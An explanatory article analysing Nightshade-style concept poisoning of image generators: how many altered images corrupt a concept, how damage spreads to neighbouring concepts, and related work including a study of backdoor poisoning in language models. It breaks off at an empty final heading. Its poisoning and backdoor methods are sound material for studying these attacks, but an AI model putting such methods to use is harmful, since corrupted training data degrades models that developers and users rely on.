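# Whether poisoning one concept in scraped image data can damage a whole image generator

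## What it means to poison one concept in an image generator

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt, such as "a dog running in snow". Its developers train it on very large numbers of captioned images, mostly collected from the web by software. LAION, a collection used to train many open models, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that the people who assemble such collections typically discard only pairs whose captions are very short or score as a poor match for the image. So anyone who publishes images online may be supplying training data and can try to corrupt it, which is called data poisoning.

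Poisoning can target a single concept, meaning a word or short phrase in a prompt that names an object or style ("dog", "fantasy art"). *Nightshade*, by Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago, raised the question of how far the damage spreads. It was released in October 2023 and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It reported that about a hundred specially altered images could corrupt one concept in a leading open model, and that this also damaged related concepts. It also reported that many such attacks at once left the model unable to produce meaningful pictures of anything.

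### How an image and its caption train the model

Stable Diffusion, the family of open models at the centre of the poisoning experiments, follows the design proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). When a model of this design is trained on a photograph captioned "a dog running in snow", an image encoder compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent representation. The training program then adds random noise to this grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the dog remains.

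A text encoder processes the caption separately, turning it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder in Stable Diffusion is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text before the generator was built.

The noisy grid and the caption vectors meet in the denoising network, a U-Net with about 860 million adjustable parameters in Stable Diffusion. The network has to predict the noise that the program added. Training nudges its parameters so as to reduce the average squared error

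$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy grid at noise level $t$, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. A caption that mentions a dog helps the network guess what lies under the noise, provided that the network has linked "dog" to the visual features of dogs. Over many pairs it acquires that link. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes it step by step under the guidance of the prompt, and passes the result through a decoder that turns the grid back into pixels.

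The link between words and image regions sits in layers called cross-attention. Each location in the image grid supplies a query vector, and each token of the caption supplies a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

in which the entry $M_{ij}$ gives the pull of token $j$ on location $i$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each location then receives an average of the token values, mixed according to its own row of weights.

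These weights can be drawn as a map for each word. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, did this for Google's Imagen generator and found that the pixels of a bear were the ones most strongly tied to the word "bear". They also copied the maps from one picture into the generation of another with a slightly different prompt, and the second picture kept the layout of the first. This result is better evidence than the maps alone because it means the weights help determine the picture.

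The effect of poisoning depends on which of these parts training can change. Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder together with the denoising network. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) assume the arrangement common in practice, in which the image encoder and text encoder stay fixed. Bad pairs then damage only the denoising network, and these researchers argue that the damage is mainly in its cross-attention.

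They illustrate this with three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, all given the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same starting noise. The first was trained on clean data, the second on data that tied "fish" to bicycles, and the third on data that tied "bird" to chandeliers. The map for "bird" showed the outline of a bird in the first two models and a chandelier in the third. Poison samples made up 1% of the image-caption pairs in each poisoned training run (200 of 20,000). A single prompt illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it, though the Nightshade paper has similar maps for a hat that became a banana and a handbag that became a fork.

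Newer generators have partly abandoned this design. SDXL, a main test model in the Nightshade paper, still uses it. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, made the U-Net three times as large and added a second text encoder. But according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), later models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that handles text and image tokens with separate sets of parameters. Experiments on U-Net models can't establish how poison affects these newer models.

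### Training from scratch and continued training

A developer can train a model from scratch, starting with a denoising network that has learned nothing, or continue training a finished model on newly collected data. Developers usually choose continued training because training from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000. Versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all continued from earlier versions, and SDXL 1.0 continued from 0.9.

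This distinction affects how to interpret a number of poison samples. In the Nightshade tests of continued training, the researchers updated each model on 100,000 image-caption pairs, so 100 poison samples made up 0.1% of the update. Compared with the roughly 600 million pairs that Stable Diffusion V2 had already trained on, the same 100 samples came to less than 0.00002%. Both figures are correct, and the smaller one sounds far more alarming, but only the 0.1% figure is a poison share as defined above.

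Continued training makes the attack harder in one way, because the existing model has already seen a great many real dogs and the poison has to override what it learned from them. A model trained from scratch has no earlier learning to override, and clean and poisoned images both influence it from the start. The published tests from scratch are small, however. The one in the Nightshade paper used a million pairs and took eight days on a single graphics processor, far less than a commercial training run.

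### Concept poisoning and its neighbours

In concept poisoning, an attacker picks a concept to corrupt, such as dogs, and an unrelated one to replace it, such as cats. The attacker then publishes image-caption pairs that associate the word "dog" with the appearance of cats. If a developer trains a model on enough of these pairs, the model starts to produce cats when prompted for dogs. The attacker needs no access to the training code or the model, but can't ensure that the pairs end up in the training set.

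The crude way to make such a pair is dirty-label poison, such as an ordinary photograph of a chandelier with a caption about a bird. Anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch, and a program that scores how well captions fit images can detect it. Clean-label poison avoids this by using, for example, a photograph of a bird, captioned as a bird, with small pixel changes that make the image encoder's output resemble its output for a chandelier. The denoising network receives the encoder's output instead of the photograph, so it gets chandelier-like features paired with the word "bird", while a person sees nothing odd.

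*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as a clean-label attack, though the term is a slightly awkward fit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "clean-label" in its taxonomy for attacks where the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. A Nightshade attacker supplies both the image and its caption, and the poison is "clean" in the sense that the two appear to match to a human.

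Three other practices are easy to confuse with concept poisoning. The first is a backdoor, which is poison that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Concept poisoning needs no trigger and affects images generated from ordinary prompts. Many backdoor attacks on diffusion models also assume that the attacker can alter the denoising steps or the training objective, but this doesn't reliably separate the two, since Ding and colleagues cite a backdoor attack that uses long descriptive prompts as triggers and leaves the training process unchanged.

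Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the whole model unusable. This has traditionally required a lot of poisoned data. According to the Nightshade paper, such attacks on image classifiers need to poison 20% of the training set, which for a web-scale generator would mean a hundred million images or more. Concept poisoning has a much narrower aim, but if enough narrow attacks can add up to general failure, they achieve the same result with less poisoned data. This is largely why the Nightshade result attracted attention.

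Glaze, an earlier tool from the same Chicago laboratory, protects an individual artist against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a finished generator (gives it a small amount of specialised further training) on as few as 20 of the artist's works. Glaze makes barely visible changes to the artwork that shift its style in the generator's feature space, so the fine-tuned copy learns a different style. In Shan and colleagues' tests with professional artists, more than 92% rated the protection successful under normal conditions. Glaze affects only the fine-tuned copy, whereas Nightshade targets the base model that all users share.

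The Nightshade paper says that Glaze assumes most of the images in the fine-tuning set are protected. That seems to slightly overstate the requirement, since 87.2% of the artists surveyed for the Glaze paper still judged it successful when only a quarter of an artist's online work was cloaked. But a quarter of a small collection is a much larger share than one pair in a thousand, and Glaze's alterations worked about as poorly as dirty-label poison when the researchers tried them as concept poison on base models.

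The tools also have different purposes. Glaze tries to stop one particular use of an artist's work, while Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed scraping in general not worthwhile. Shan's (2025) dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, presents both as defences for people whose work developers use without permission, but "attack" is still an accurate word for what happens to the model.

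### How researchers measure the damage

The attack success rate is the share of generated images that don't show the prompted concept. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per concept and used a CLIP-based classifier to assign each one to an object or style from a fixed list. An image counted as a success if its label didn't match the prompted concept. Clean models make mistakes too, but this baseline rate stayed below 8% for all four models tested. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately the prompt described the image, and counted the two lowest ratings as successes. In the dirty-label tests, people generally scored the attacks as more successful than the classifier did.

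A success rate of this kind treats a perfect cat and a meaningless smear the same, because neither is a dog. A classifier with a fixed list of labels must also label the smear, and may happen to label it a dog. The classifier also accepted some useless images as correct, such as the six-legged dogs that poisoned models sometimes produced. When the researchers asked people about images the classifier had marked correct, people judged 40% usable with 25 poison samples in the training data and 20% with 50. So the success rate can understate the harm to the poisoned concept, and it doesn't measure harm to concepts that nobody tested.

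The Nightshade paper uses two other measures for the model as a whole. The alignment score uses CLIP to measure how well an image fits its prompt, and higher is better. Clean SDXL scored 0.33 and a program that outputs random noise scored 0.20, so almost all meaningful differences fall within a range of 0.13, and a drop that looks trivial may be serious. The score is a poor measure of image quality. It is also averaged over prompts, so a drop from 0.33 to 0.317 could mean that a tenth of them fell to the level of noise while the rest were untouched, or that every prompt got slightly worse.

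The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. Clean SDXL scored 15.0 and random noise 49.4. FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a generator that produced flawless cats for every dog prompt and flawless dogs for every cat prompt could still score well. Scores also depend on which real images are used, so they are best compared within a single experiment.

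Neither average is enough to show that damage has reached unrelated concepts. That requires prompting the model for things that were neither poisoned nor close to anything poisoned, and examining those results separately.

### Three claims about the damage

Accounts of Nightshade tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The concept fails. After someone poisons "dog", prompts for a dog no longer produce one.
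- Its neighbours fail. Prompts for "puppy" or "husky" go wrong as well, although no poison sample was aimed at those words. Shan and colleagues call this bleed-through. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, call it spillover, but they take it from the Nightshade results and did not test it again.
- The whole model fails. Prompts for a seashell or a balloon yield incoherent pictures, although neither concept is related to anything poisoned. Ding and colleagues call this model implosion.

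Each claim could hold without the one after it. A model might lose "dog" and keep "puppy", or lose every word for a dog and still draw seashells well. Unlike tests of the other two claims, the published tests of the claim about the whole model poison hundreds of concepts at once. Ding and colleagues poisoned only "fish" and still got a bird when they asked for one.

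## Why a small number of images can corrupt one concept

Before Nightshade, people commonly assumed that poisoning an image generator would take millions of images. Shan and colleagues cite earlier backdoor attacks that required poisoning about 5% of a classifier's training set and half of a diffusion model's. Even 1% of a web-scale dataset is millions of images, more than almost any attacker could supply.

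A small number of poisoned images may be enough to corrupt one concept because any one concept appears in only a small part of a generator's enormous training set. The argument is that poison aimed at "dog" competes with clean pictures of dogs and closely related things, while pictures of bridges or wedding cakes make little difference. An attacker would then only have to outweigh the dog pictures. Counting captions can show how rare a concept is, but it takes experiments to test whether poison really competes only with related images.

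### How rare most concepts are

Shan and colleagues treated every noun in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used subset of LAION with 600 million image-caption pairs, as a concept and counted how often each one appeared. Over 92% of these concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the pairs, which the researchers call concept sparsity. Even ten words that people often use in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial generator, had a mean frequency of only 0.07%, ranging from 0.22% for "night" to 0.0087% for "alien".

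These small shares can still amount to many images. A concept at 0.04% has 240,000 images, and "dog", at about 0.1%, has about 600,000. Shan's dissertation puts the number of training samples for a given concept "on the order of thousands". That may be true of obscure nouns, but the concepts attacked in the experiments averaged 986,000 clean images in the data used to train the existing models.

The figures so far are word frequencies, the share of captions that contain the word itself. The word frequency for "dog" leaves out pictures captioned "puppy", although the model learns much the same thing from them. Shan and colleagues therefore also calculated a semantic frequency, which adds the image-caption pairs for related concepts. They counted two concepts as related if CLIP's text encoder placed them close together, with a cutoff based on the distances between known synonyms. By this measure,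 over 92% of concepts still each accounted for less than 0.2% of the pairs.

Word frequency and semantic frequency differ greatly for some words. "Fantasy" has similar values on both, at 0.040% and 0.047%, but "neon" has a word frequency of 0.024% and a semantic frequency of 0.93%. "Neon" is therefore rarer than "fantasy" by word frequency but about twenty times as common by semantic frequency. When the researchers attacked 15 objects of varying rarity with mislabelled images, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt. Semantic frequency matched these results better than word frequency did, so it is the better guide to how much clean data the poison has to overcome.

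Both measures count captions, and a caption can name a concept that its image doesn't show. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that faces and art styles in LAION appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions named them. If the same is true of objects, caption counts considerably overstate how many clean images show each concept.

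A study by Verma and colleagues gives some independent support for the idea that a few hundred images can matter among billions. They compared how well Stable Diffusion models reproduced hundreds of people and styles with how many images of each were in the training data. The models began to imitate a person or style recognisably at between 200 and 600 images, in datasets of at least 2.3 billion image-text pairs. The researchers inferred this from finished models because training new ones with different numbers of images would have cost too much, so they had to assume that all faces and styles are about equally easy to learn. The comparison with poisoning is also imperfect, because teaching a model an unfamiliar face is easier than overriding what it has learned about dogs.

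### Results on four models

The researchers first tried dirty-label poison, the crudest version of the attack, on 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs and updated three open models that were already trained (Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 pairs each.

In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean images. After 500 mislabelled images were added, the classifier measured an attack success rate of 77% and human raters 82%. With 1,000, the rates rose to 92% and 98%. The models that were already trained were somewhat harder to corrupt, but 750 samples still produced a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 produced over 90%. Example pictures from SDXL showed only weak effects at 500 samples and an obvious change at 1,000.

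A thousand samples made up about 0.1% of the training data in the first case and 1% in the others, well below the shares that attacks on classifiers had required. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. The researchers think this is because a style usually covers the whole picture and an object only part of it.

Mislabelled images are "fairly easy to remove", Shan told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*. Attackers also don't know which websites a developer will scrape or when, and they can't alter images already collected. Much of the poison may never reach a training set, so an attack that needs 1,000 samples there could require many more online.

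Nightshade needs far fewer poisoned samples. It succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 samples and over 84% with 200, and the researchers say about 100 are enough for all four models. On SDXL, the success rate measured by the classifier was 85% with 100 samples and 96% with 200. Another test in the same work found 91% for SDXL with 200 samples, so differences of a few points between results shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

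The damage also didn't depend on the wording of the prompt. For each poisoned concept, the researchers wrote more than 300 prompts that put it in a new setting, showed it from another angle, rendered it in an artist's style or changed a property such as its colour. SDXL failed on 89–91% of the images, about the same rate as for a simple prompt like "a photo of a dog".

The conditions in these tests favoured the attack. The researchers prepared the poison using a clean copy of the model they then attacked, and success was mostly lower when they prepared it with a different model.

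### Why consistent poison outweighs varied clean images

Each image-caption pair used in training changes the model's parameters slightly. Clean pictures captioned "dog" show greyhounds, cartoon puppies and partly hidden terriers, and their captions also mention owners, places and the weather. Some don't show a dog at all. The changes from these pairs go in many directions and partly cancel out, so the model is slow to learn what the dog pictures have in common.

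Nightshade samples are much more uniform. Their captions focus on the attacked concept, such as "dog", and the image encoder's output for each one resembles its output for a typical example of the same replacement, such as a cat. Nearly every sample therefore pushes the model towards the same wrong association. A hundred of them can affect what the model learns about the word "dog" more than a much larger number of ordinary dog pictures.

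A simplified model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that each of $n_c$ related clean images moves the model by an average amount $a$ towards the right association, after the cancelling, and that each of $n_p$ poison samples moves it by $b$ towards the wrong one. The poison prevails when

$$n_p\, b > n_c\, a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{n_p}{n_c} > \frac{a}{b}.$$

If $a/b$ stays constant, the number of poison samples needed is proportional to the amount of related clean data and does not depend on the size of the whole dataset. Making the poison more consistent raises $b$ and lowers the number needed. The formula simplifies real training, where the push from an image changes as the model learns.

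Some evidence suggests that consistency matters, not just hidden changes to pixels. When Shan and colleagues made poison with the Glaze method, they needed about 800 samples, close to the number for mislabelled images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the two methods also differ in other ways, but it does rule out the idea that any invisible change would work equally well.

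### How the number depends on the amount of clean data

In an update of 100,000 pairs, the size used for the three finished models, a concept with a word frequency of 0.07% would have about 70 new clean images, so 100 poison samples would outnumber them.

The concepts that the researchers attacked were probably more common than this. They averaged 986,000 images each in roughly 600 million pairs, or about 0.16%, which would mean some 160 fresh clean images per update. In either case, the poisoned and fresh clean images are similar in number. The Nightshade paper gives the size of the update as 100,000 pairs in its main text but 50,000 in an appendix, and the smaller figure would halve the clean counts.

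*The Alignment Illusion* classifies Nightshade as an attack on supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. That classification fits the three updated models but not the one trained from scratch, which is the better test of how clean data affects the attack.

To run that test, Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean images related to the attacked concept and measured how much Nightshade poison it took to reach a 90% success rate. The amount needed rose linearly, averaging about 2% of the number of related clean images, so in the formula above, one poison sample offset about fifty clean ones. *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), the earlier version of the Nightshade paper, had put the amount needed at "comparable" in size to the clean data for the targeted prompt, a much weaker result than one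 to fifty.

The straight line supports the claim that poison competes with related images. It also means that the number of poison samples needed depends on the training data. If a developer trains from scratch on more pictures of dogs, the attacker needs more poison. Applying the 2% ratio to the concept counts from LAION-Aesthetic gives a rough estimate of how many poison samples an attack on a full-scale training run might need.

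| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related images in 600 million pairs | Poison samples at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 | about 5,600 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 5.6 million | about 112,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

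The last column is an extrapolation from a model trained on one million pairs. The graph in Shan's dissertation covers concepts with 5,000 to 100,000 related clean images. The count for "fantasy" is almost three times the top of that range, and the count for "portrait" is almost two hundred times the top. The count for "alien" falls within the range, but the full dataset would be 600 times larger than the one tested. A commercial developer would also train a bigger network for longer, and the ratio could rise or fall.

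The line may also be inexact at the low end. For a concept with 2,260 related images, the average in the original million pairs, it predicts 90% success with about 45 samples. The reported success rate with 50 samples was 70–80%, although that figure covers all four models.

Still, thousands of samples for a fairly rare concept fits what the Nightshade team said at the time. Muffett (2023), in *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, reproduces a press report in which Ben Zhao, one of the paper's authors, said that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models trained on billions of images. A group of artists could plausibly publish 5,600 altered images, but getting 394,000 into one training set would be much harder.

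The 2% ratio doesn't carry over to continued training. Two percent of the 986,000 images from which the finished models had already learned each concept would be almost 20,000 poison samples, while 2% of the 160 or so fresh images in the update would be about three. The attack actually needed around 100, probably because the old images no longer counteract the poison during the update, but the parameters they shaped remain and take some training to change. Shan and colleagues measured how the number of poison samples needed grows with related clean data only on the model trained from scratch, so how many an update of, say, ten million pairs would require is unknown.

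*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when language models were fine-tuned on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean samples, a backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poison samples at every size. Anthropic, which did the research with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the number stayed nearly constant regardless of model size and training data size. With Nightshade, by contrast, a twentyfold increase in related clean data raised the number of poison samples needed from about 100 to about 2,000.

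The two findings are probably compatible. A backdoor responds to a trigger that ordinary text rarely or never contains, so extra clean text contributes almost nothing that competes with the poison. But Shan and colleagues added clean images of the concept they were attacking. An attack on a single picture is more like the backdoor, because very little clean data bears on one picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of a dataset of 400 million, changed how a CLIP model labelled one chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

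*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of poisoned images that make generators insert a logo into their pictures, builds on concept sparsity. It found that the attack worked with a smaller share of poisoned images when the associated caption terms were rare in the clean data, because fewer clean images interfered with the poisoned ones.

Training settings also affect how many poison samples an attack needs. In the language-model experiments, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised that number from 20 to 90 with the same amount of clean data. An image generator trained with a lower learning rate than Shan and colleagues used might therefore be harder to attack, though the evidence for this comes from text. Collecting more data should help only as far as it adds clean examples of the attacked concept. Another hundred million pairs would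 do little to protect "dragon" if few of them contained dragons.

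## How far the damage to one concept spreads to others

An attack on "dog" also spoils pictures of puppies and huskies. Shan and colleagues concluded that this bleed-through would defeat software that rewrites prompts to avoid the poisoned word, for example by asking the model for a "big puppy" whenever a user typed "dog".

If bleed-through from an attack on "dog" ruins only "puppy" and a dozen similar words, the generator remains useful for nearly everything else. Damage that also reached horses, furniture and watercolours would be far more serious. To tell these cases apart, the researchers measured how closely two concepts are related by the distance between them in the text encoder's output.

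### Distance between concepts

The text encoder usually gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. If each vector gives the coordinates of a point, the distance between concepts $c$ and $c'$ is the length of the straight line between their points,

$$d(c, c') = \lVert \tau(c) - \tau(c') \rVert_2,$$

where $\tau(c)$ is the encoder's output for $c$. The concepts nearest to "dog" are mostly synonyms and close relatives such as "hound", "canine" and "puppy". The units mean nothing by themselves, but the cutoff for related concepts in the semantic frequencies, 4.8, is a useful reference point.

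A little algebra suggests why close neighbours share the damage. If the text encoder stays fixed during training, as it usually does, poison can't move the points, but it can change the layers that use them. A cross-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W$ to get the token's value. If poison changes this matrix by $\Delta W$, the value for a concept $c$ shifts by $\Delta W\,\tau(c)$, and the shifts for two concepts satisfy

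$$\lVert \Delta W\,\tau(c) - \Delta W\,\tau(c') \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, d(c, c'),$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch a vector. If "dog" and "puppy" are close together, their values must shift in nearly the same way.

This is a simplification, since it covers a single layer and ignores the other words in a prompt. The inequality gives a reason to expect that poisoning "dog" will also damage "puppy". But it puts no useful limit on the shift for a distant concept such as "bridge", so only an experiment can show whether the poison damages that concept too.

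### The distance test on SDXL

Shan and colleagues ran this experiment on SDXL. They grouped 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned one and used a CLIP-based classifier to measure the attack success rate in each group. For a concept that nobody attacked, this rate is the share of images that the classifier marks as wrong. The counts and rates below are averages.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Failure rate, 100 poison samples | Failure rate, 200 poison samples | Failure rate, 300 poison samples |
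|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 300 poison samples, the five nearest concepts fail almost as often as the poisoned one. The rate is still 88% in the next band and 55% in the one after that, but it drops to 6% for the remaining 1,929 concepts. Clean models fail on up to 8% of images anyway, so 6% is no sign of damage. (The caption printed with these results describes the rate as rising with distance, but the figures and the main text both show it falling.)

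To estimate the total damage from one attack, multiply the number of concepts in each band by its failure rate and add up the results. With 300 samples, leaving out the most distant band, this gives

$$1(0.97) + 5(0.96) + 13(0.88) + 52(0.55) \approx 45.8.$$

The attack therefore does as much harm as the complete loss of about 46 concepts out of 2,000, or 2.3%. With 100 samples, the same calculation gives about 25 concepts. Both totals include the mistakes a clean model would make on these 71 concepts. At an error rate of 8%, those mistakes would account for at most six concepts in either total.

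Leaving out the most distant band greatly changes the total. A 6% failure rate across its 1,929 concepts is equivalent to every image failing for about 116 concepts, more than twice the total for all the other bands together. Nearly all of those failures would probably have happened without any poison, so including them would wrongly suggest that a single attack on "dog" does most of its harm to concepts unrelated to dogs.

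These figures support the claim that one attack spreads locally, and they show that extra poison harms the neighbours much more than the target. Going from 100 to 300 samples raises the failure rate on the poisoned concept by only 12 percentage points, because it was already high, but total damage rises from the equivalent of 25 concepts to 46. More than four-fifths of the increase comes from the 52 concepts at distances between 6.0 and 9.0. The roughly 100 samples needed to corrupt one concept are therefore a poor guide to how many it takes to corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

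The 52 concepts in that band are also beyond the 4.8 cutoff. If the two sets of distances use the same scale, bleed-through reaches many concepts that Shan and colleagues did not count as related when they estimated how much clean data an attack has to overcome.

The count of 46 concepts is less reliable than the share of 2.3%. The captions in LAION-Aesthetic contain 22,833 distinct English words, so the test probably left out many nouns, and a longer list would contain more neighbours of "dog". A count also gives every word equal weight, although losing "puppy" would affect more users than losing an obscure noun at the same distance from "dog".

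The study also lacks a separate clean baseline for each band. The figure of under 8% comes from clean models prompted for the 121 objects and styles that the researchers attacked, which they chose to be distinct from one another. A classifier may confuse a hound with a husky more often than a dog with a boat, so some failures among the nearest concepts may be ordinary classification errors. But a fixed rate of classification error can't explain why the failure rate at distances between 6.0 and 9.0 rises from 22% to 55% as the amount of poison increases.

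### Relations that text distance misses

Two concepts can be closely connected in pictures without being close in the text encoder's space. "A dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart there, but fantasy art often shows dragons. Shan and colleagues report that poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged "dragon". In their example pictures from SDXL, made after training on 200 poison samples, it also damaged pictures for the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan", which doesn't mention fantasy but names a well-known fantasy artist. Pictures in the style of Van Gogh remained intact.

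The researchers also ran a larger test with 195 artists and the 28 styles they are known for, so the evidence isn't limited to a few pictures that could be lucky choices. They poisoned a style and then prompted the model with only an artist's name, for example asking for "a painting by Picasso" after poisoning "cubism". With 100 poison samples, these prompts failed 77–81% of the time across the four models. The failure rate rose to 91–96% with 200 samples and 96–99% with 300. On SDXL, poisoning a style damaged prompts with an artist's name about as much as poisoning a concept damaged prompts for its nearest synonyms in the distance test.

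The likely reason is that the model learned the name and the style from many of the same pictures. Prompts for Whelan and for fantasy art rely on similar visual features, so poison that changes how the model produces those features would affect both. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Shan and colleagues did not report how far each artist's name was from the matching style in the text encoder's space, and some pairs may be close.

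The artist test also needs its own clean baseline. Picasso painted many works that aren't cubist, so a clean model prompted with his name may sometimes produce a picture that a classifier assigns to another style. This would overstate the damage, though such errors are unlikely to account for failure rates above 90%.

Given these results, the distance table slightly underestimates the spread. Its concepts are probably ordinary nouns, like those in the other Nightshade concept lists, so it would omit artists' names. The artist test covers about seven artists per style, so an attack on one style might add about seven damaged names to the total.

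The average for the most distant band could also obscure damage to a few concepts. If 20 of the band's 1,929 concepts failed completely because of the poison, the average failure rate would rise by only one percentage point. The rate in the table does rise from 5% to 6% between 200 and 300 samples, which could reflect a few damaged concepts like "dragon", random variation or just rounding. The table rules out widespread damage among distant concepts but can't show that every one is safe.

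Attackers can also increase the spread deliberately. Shan and colleagues tested a variant of Nightshade that did more harm to neighbouring concepts with the same number of samples. With 100 samples, the failure rate for concepts at distances between 6.0 and 9.0 rose from 22% to 32%, and the total damage rose from the equivalent of about 25 concepts to about 32. The largest increase in any band was 11 percentage points. The variant was one or two points less effective on the poisoned concept itself. The damage still remained local, with the failure rate for the most distant concepts staying at 5–6%.

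### Evidence from other research groups

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) also observed bleed-through in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They studied how a malicious supplier could alter Stable Diffusion so that a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produces a hateful meme. The attack worked, but after they fine-tuned the model to associate cats with an antisemitic caricature, prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes also produced images resembling the caricature. They call these unintended changes "side effects", which are a problem for the attacker because they make the tampering easier to notice.

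To explain the side effects, Wu and colleagues measured how similar two concepts look to the model, without using distances between words. They generated a set of images for each of two prompts with the clean model, then used BLIP, a model that relates images to text, to compare every image in one set with every image in the other. The conceptual similarity of prompts $p$ and $q$ is the average,

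$$S(p, q) = \frac{1}{|I_p|\,|I_q|} \sum_{i \in I_p} \sum_{j \in I_q} \mathrm{sim}(i, j),$$

where $I_p$ and $I_q$ are the two sets of images and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of BLIP's outputs. The side effects weakened as this similarity fell, for all four memes and whether the attack was on "cat" or "dog". A measure of this kind might also detect the connection between Whelan and fantasy art, because it depends on what the pictures look like.

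The pattern agrees with Nightshade's, but it rests on only three untargeted concepts per attack. Trucks were the least similar to "cat", at 60%, and Wu and colleagues say this similarity is why even trucks were affected. This explanation is hard to judge without knowing how much of the 60% comes from features that any two photographs share.

The training data probably explains most of why an attack on cats damaged airplanes in this study, while distant concepts escaped damage in the SDXL table. The attacker in the study by Wu and colleagues controls the fine-tuning, and the basic attack used only 5 to 50 images, all of them poisoned, so the fine-tuning included no clean pictures of airplanes. The Nightshade tests mixed at most a few hundred poison samples with 100,000 clean pairs, which would have included many pictures of vehicles and other unrelated things.

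The lack of clean data also lowered overall image quality. After fine-tuning on 20 copies and variants of the antisemitic caricature, the model's FID on a general set of prompts rose from 40.4 to about 92. This is severe damage from 20 images, but it is weak evidence about scraped training data, where an attacker can't remove the clean images.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, found much less general damage when they mixed poison with clean data. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. With over 50 poison samples, one attack made the model LLaVA-1.5 identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time. The poisoned models still scored close to the clean models on VizWiz and GQA, two general benchmarks of questions about images. This held for all four attacks and for a second model, MiniGPT-v2.

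The poison share was also much higher than in the Nightshade tests. Xu and colleagues added up to 200 poison samples to 3,500 clean pairs, a share of 5.4% (they report 5.7% because they divide by the clean pairs alone). A model can evidently train on a fairly large share of poison about one subject without becoming worse in general.

Stable benchmark scores don't rule out bleed-through. Xu and colleagues did not test neighbouring concepts, for example by checking whether the poisoned model also misidentified other politicians. Such errors would barely change a general benchmark score. Averaged over all 2,000 concepts, the SDXL results would show the 300-sample attack lowering the overall success rate by only about two percentage points, even though it ruined most pictures of the concepts most closely related to the poisoned one. A model that describes pictures may also respond to poison differently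 from one that draws them.

No other laboratory seems to have directly repeated the SDXL distance test. Martin and colleagues offer an explanation, "shared structure in embedding space", which fits the algebra above, but they offer no new test. The study by Wu and colleagues is the closest to an independent check. It supports the general pattern that concepts more similar to the poisoned one are damaged more, but it does not confirm any of the failure rates. It also does not show that the pattern holds for newer designs, since all the models were versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net.

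### Whether bleed-through is a failure or ordinary generalisation

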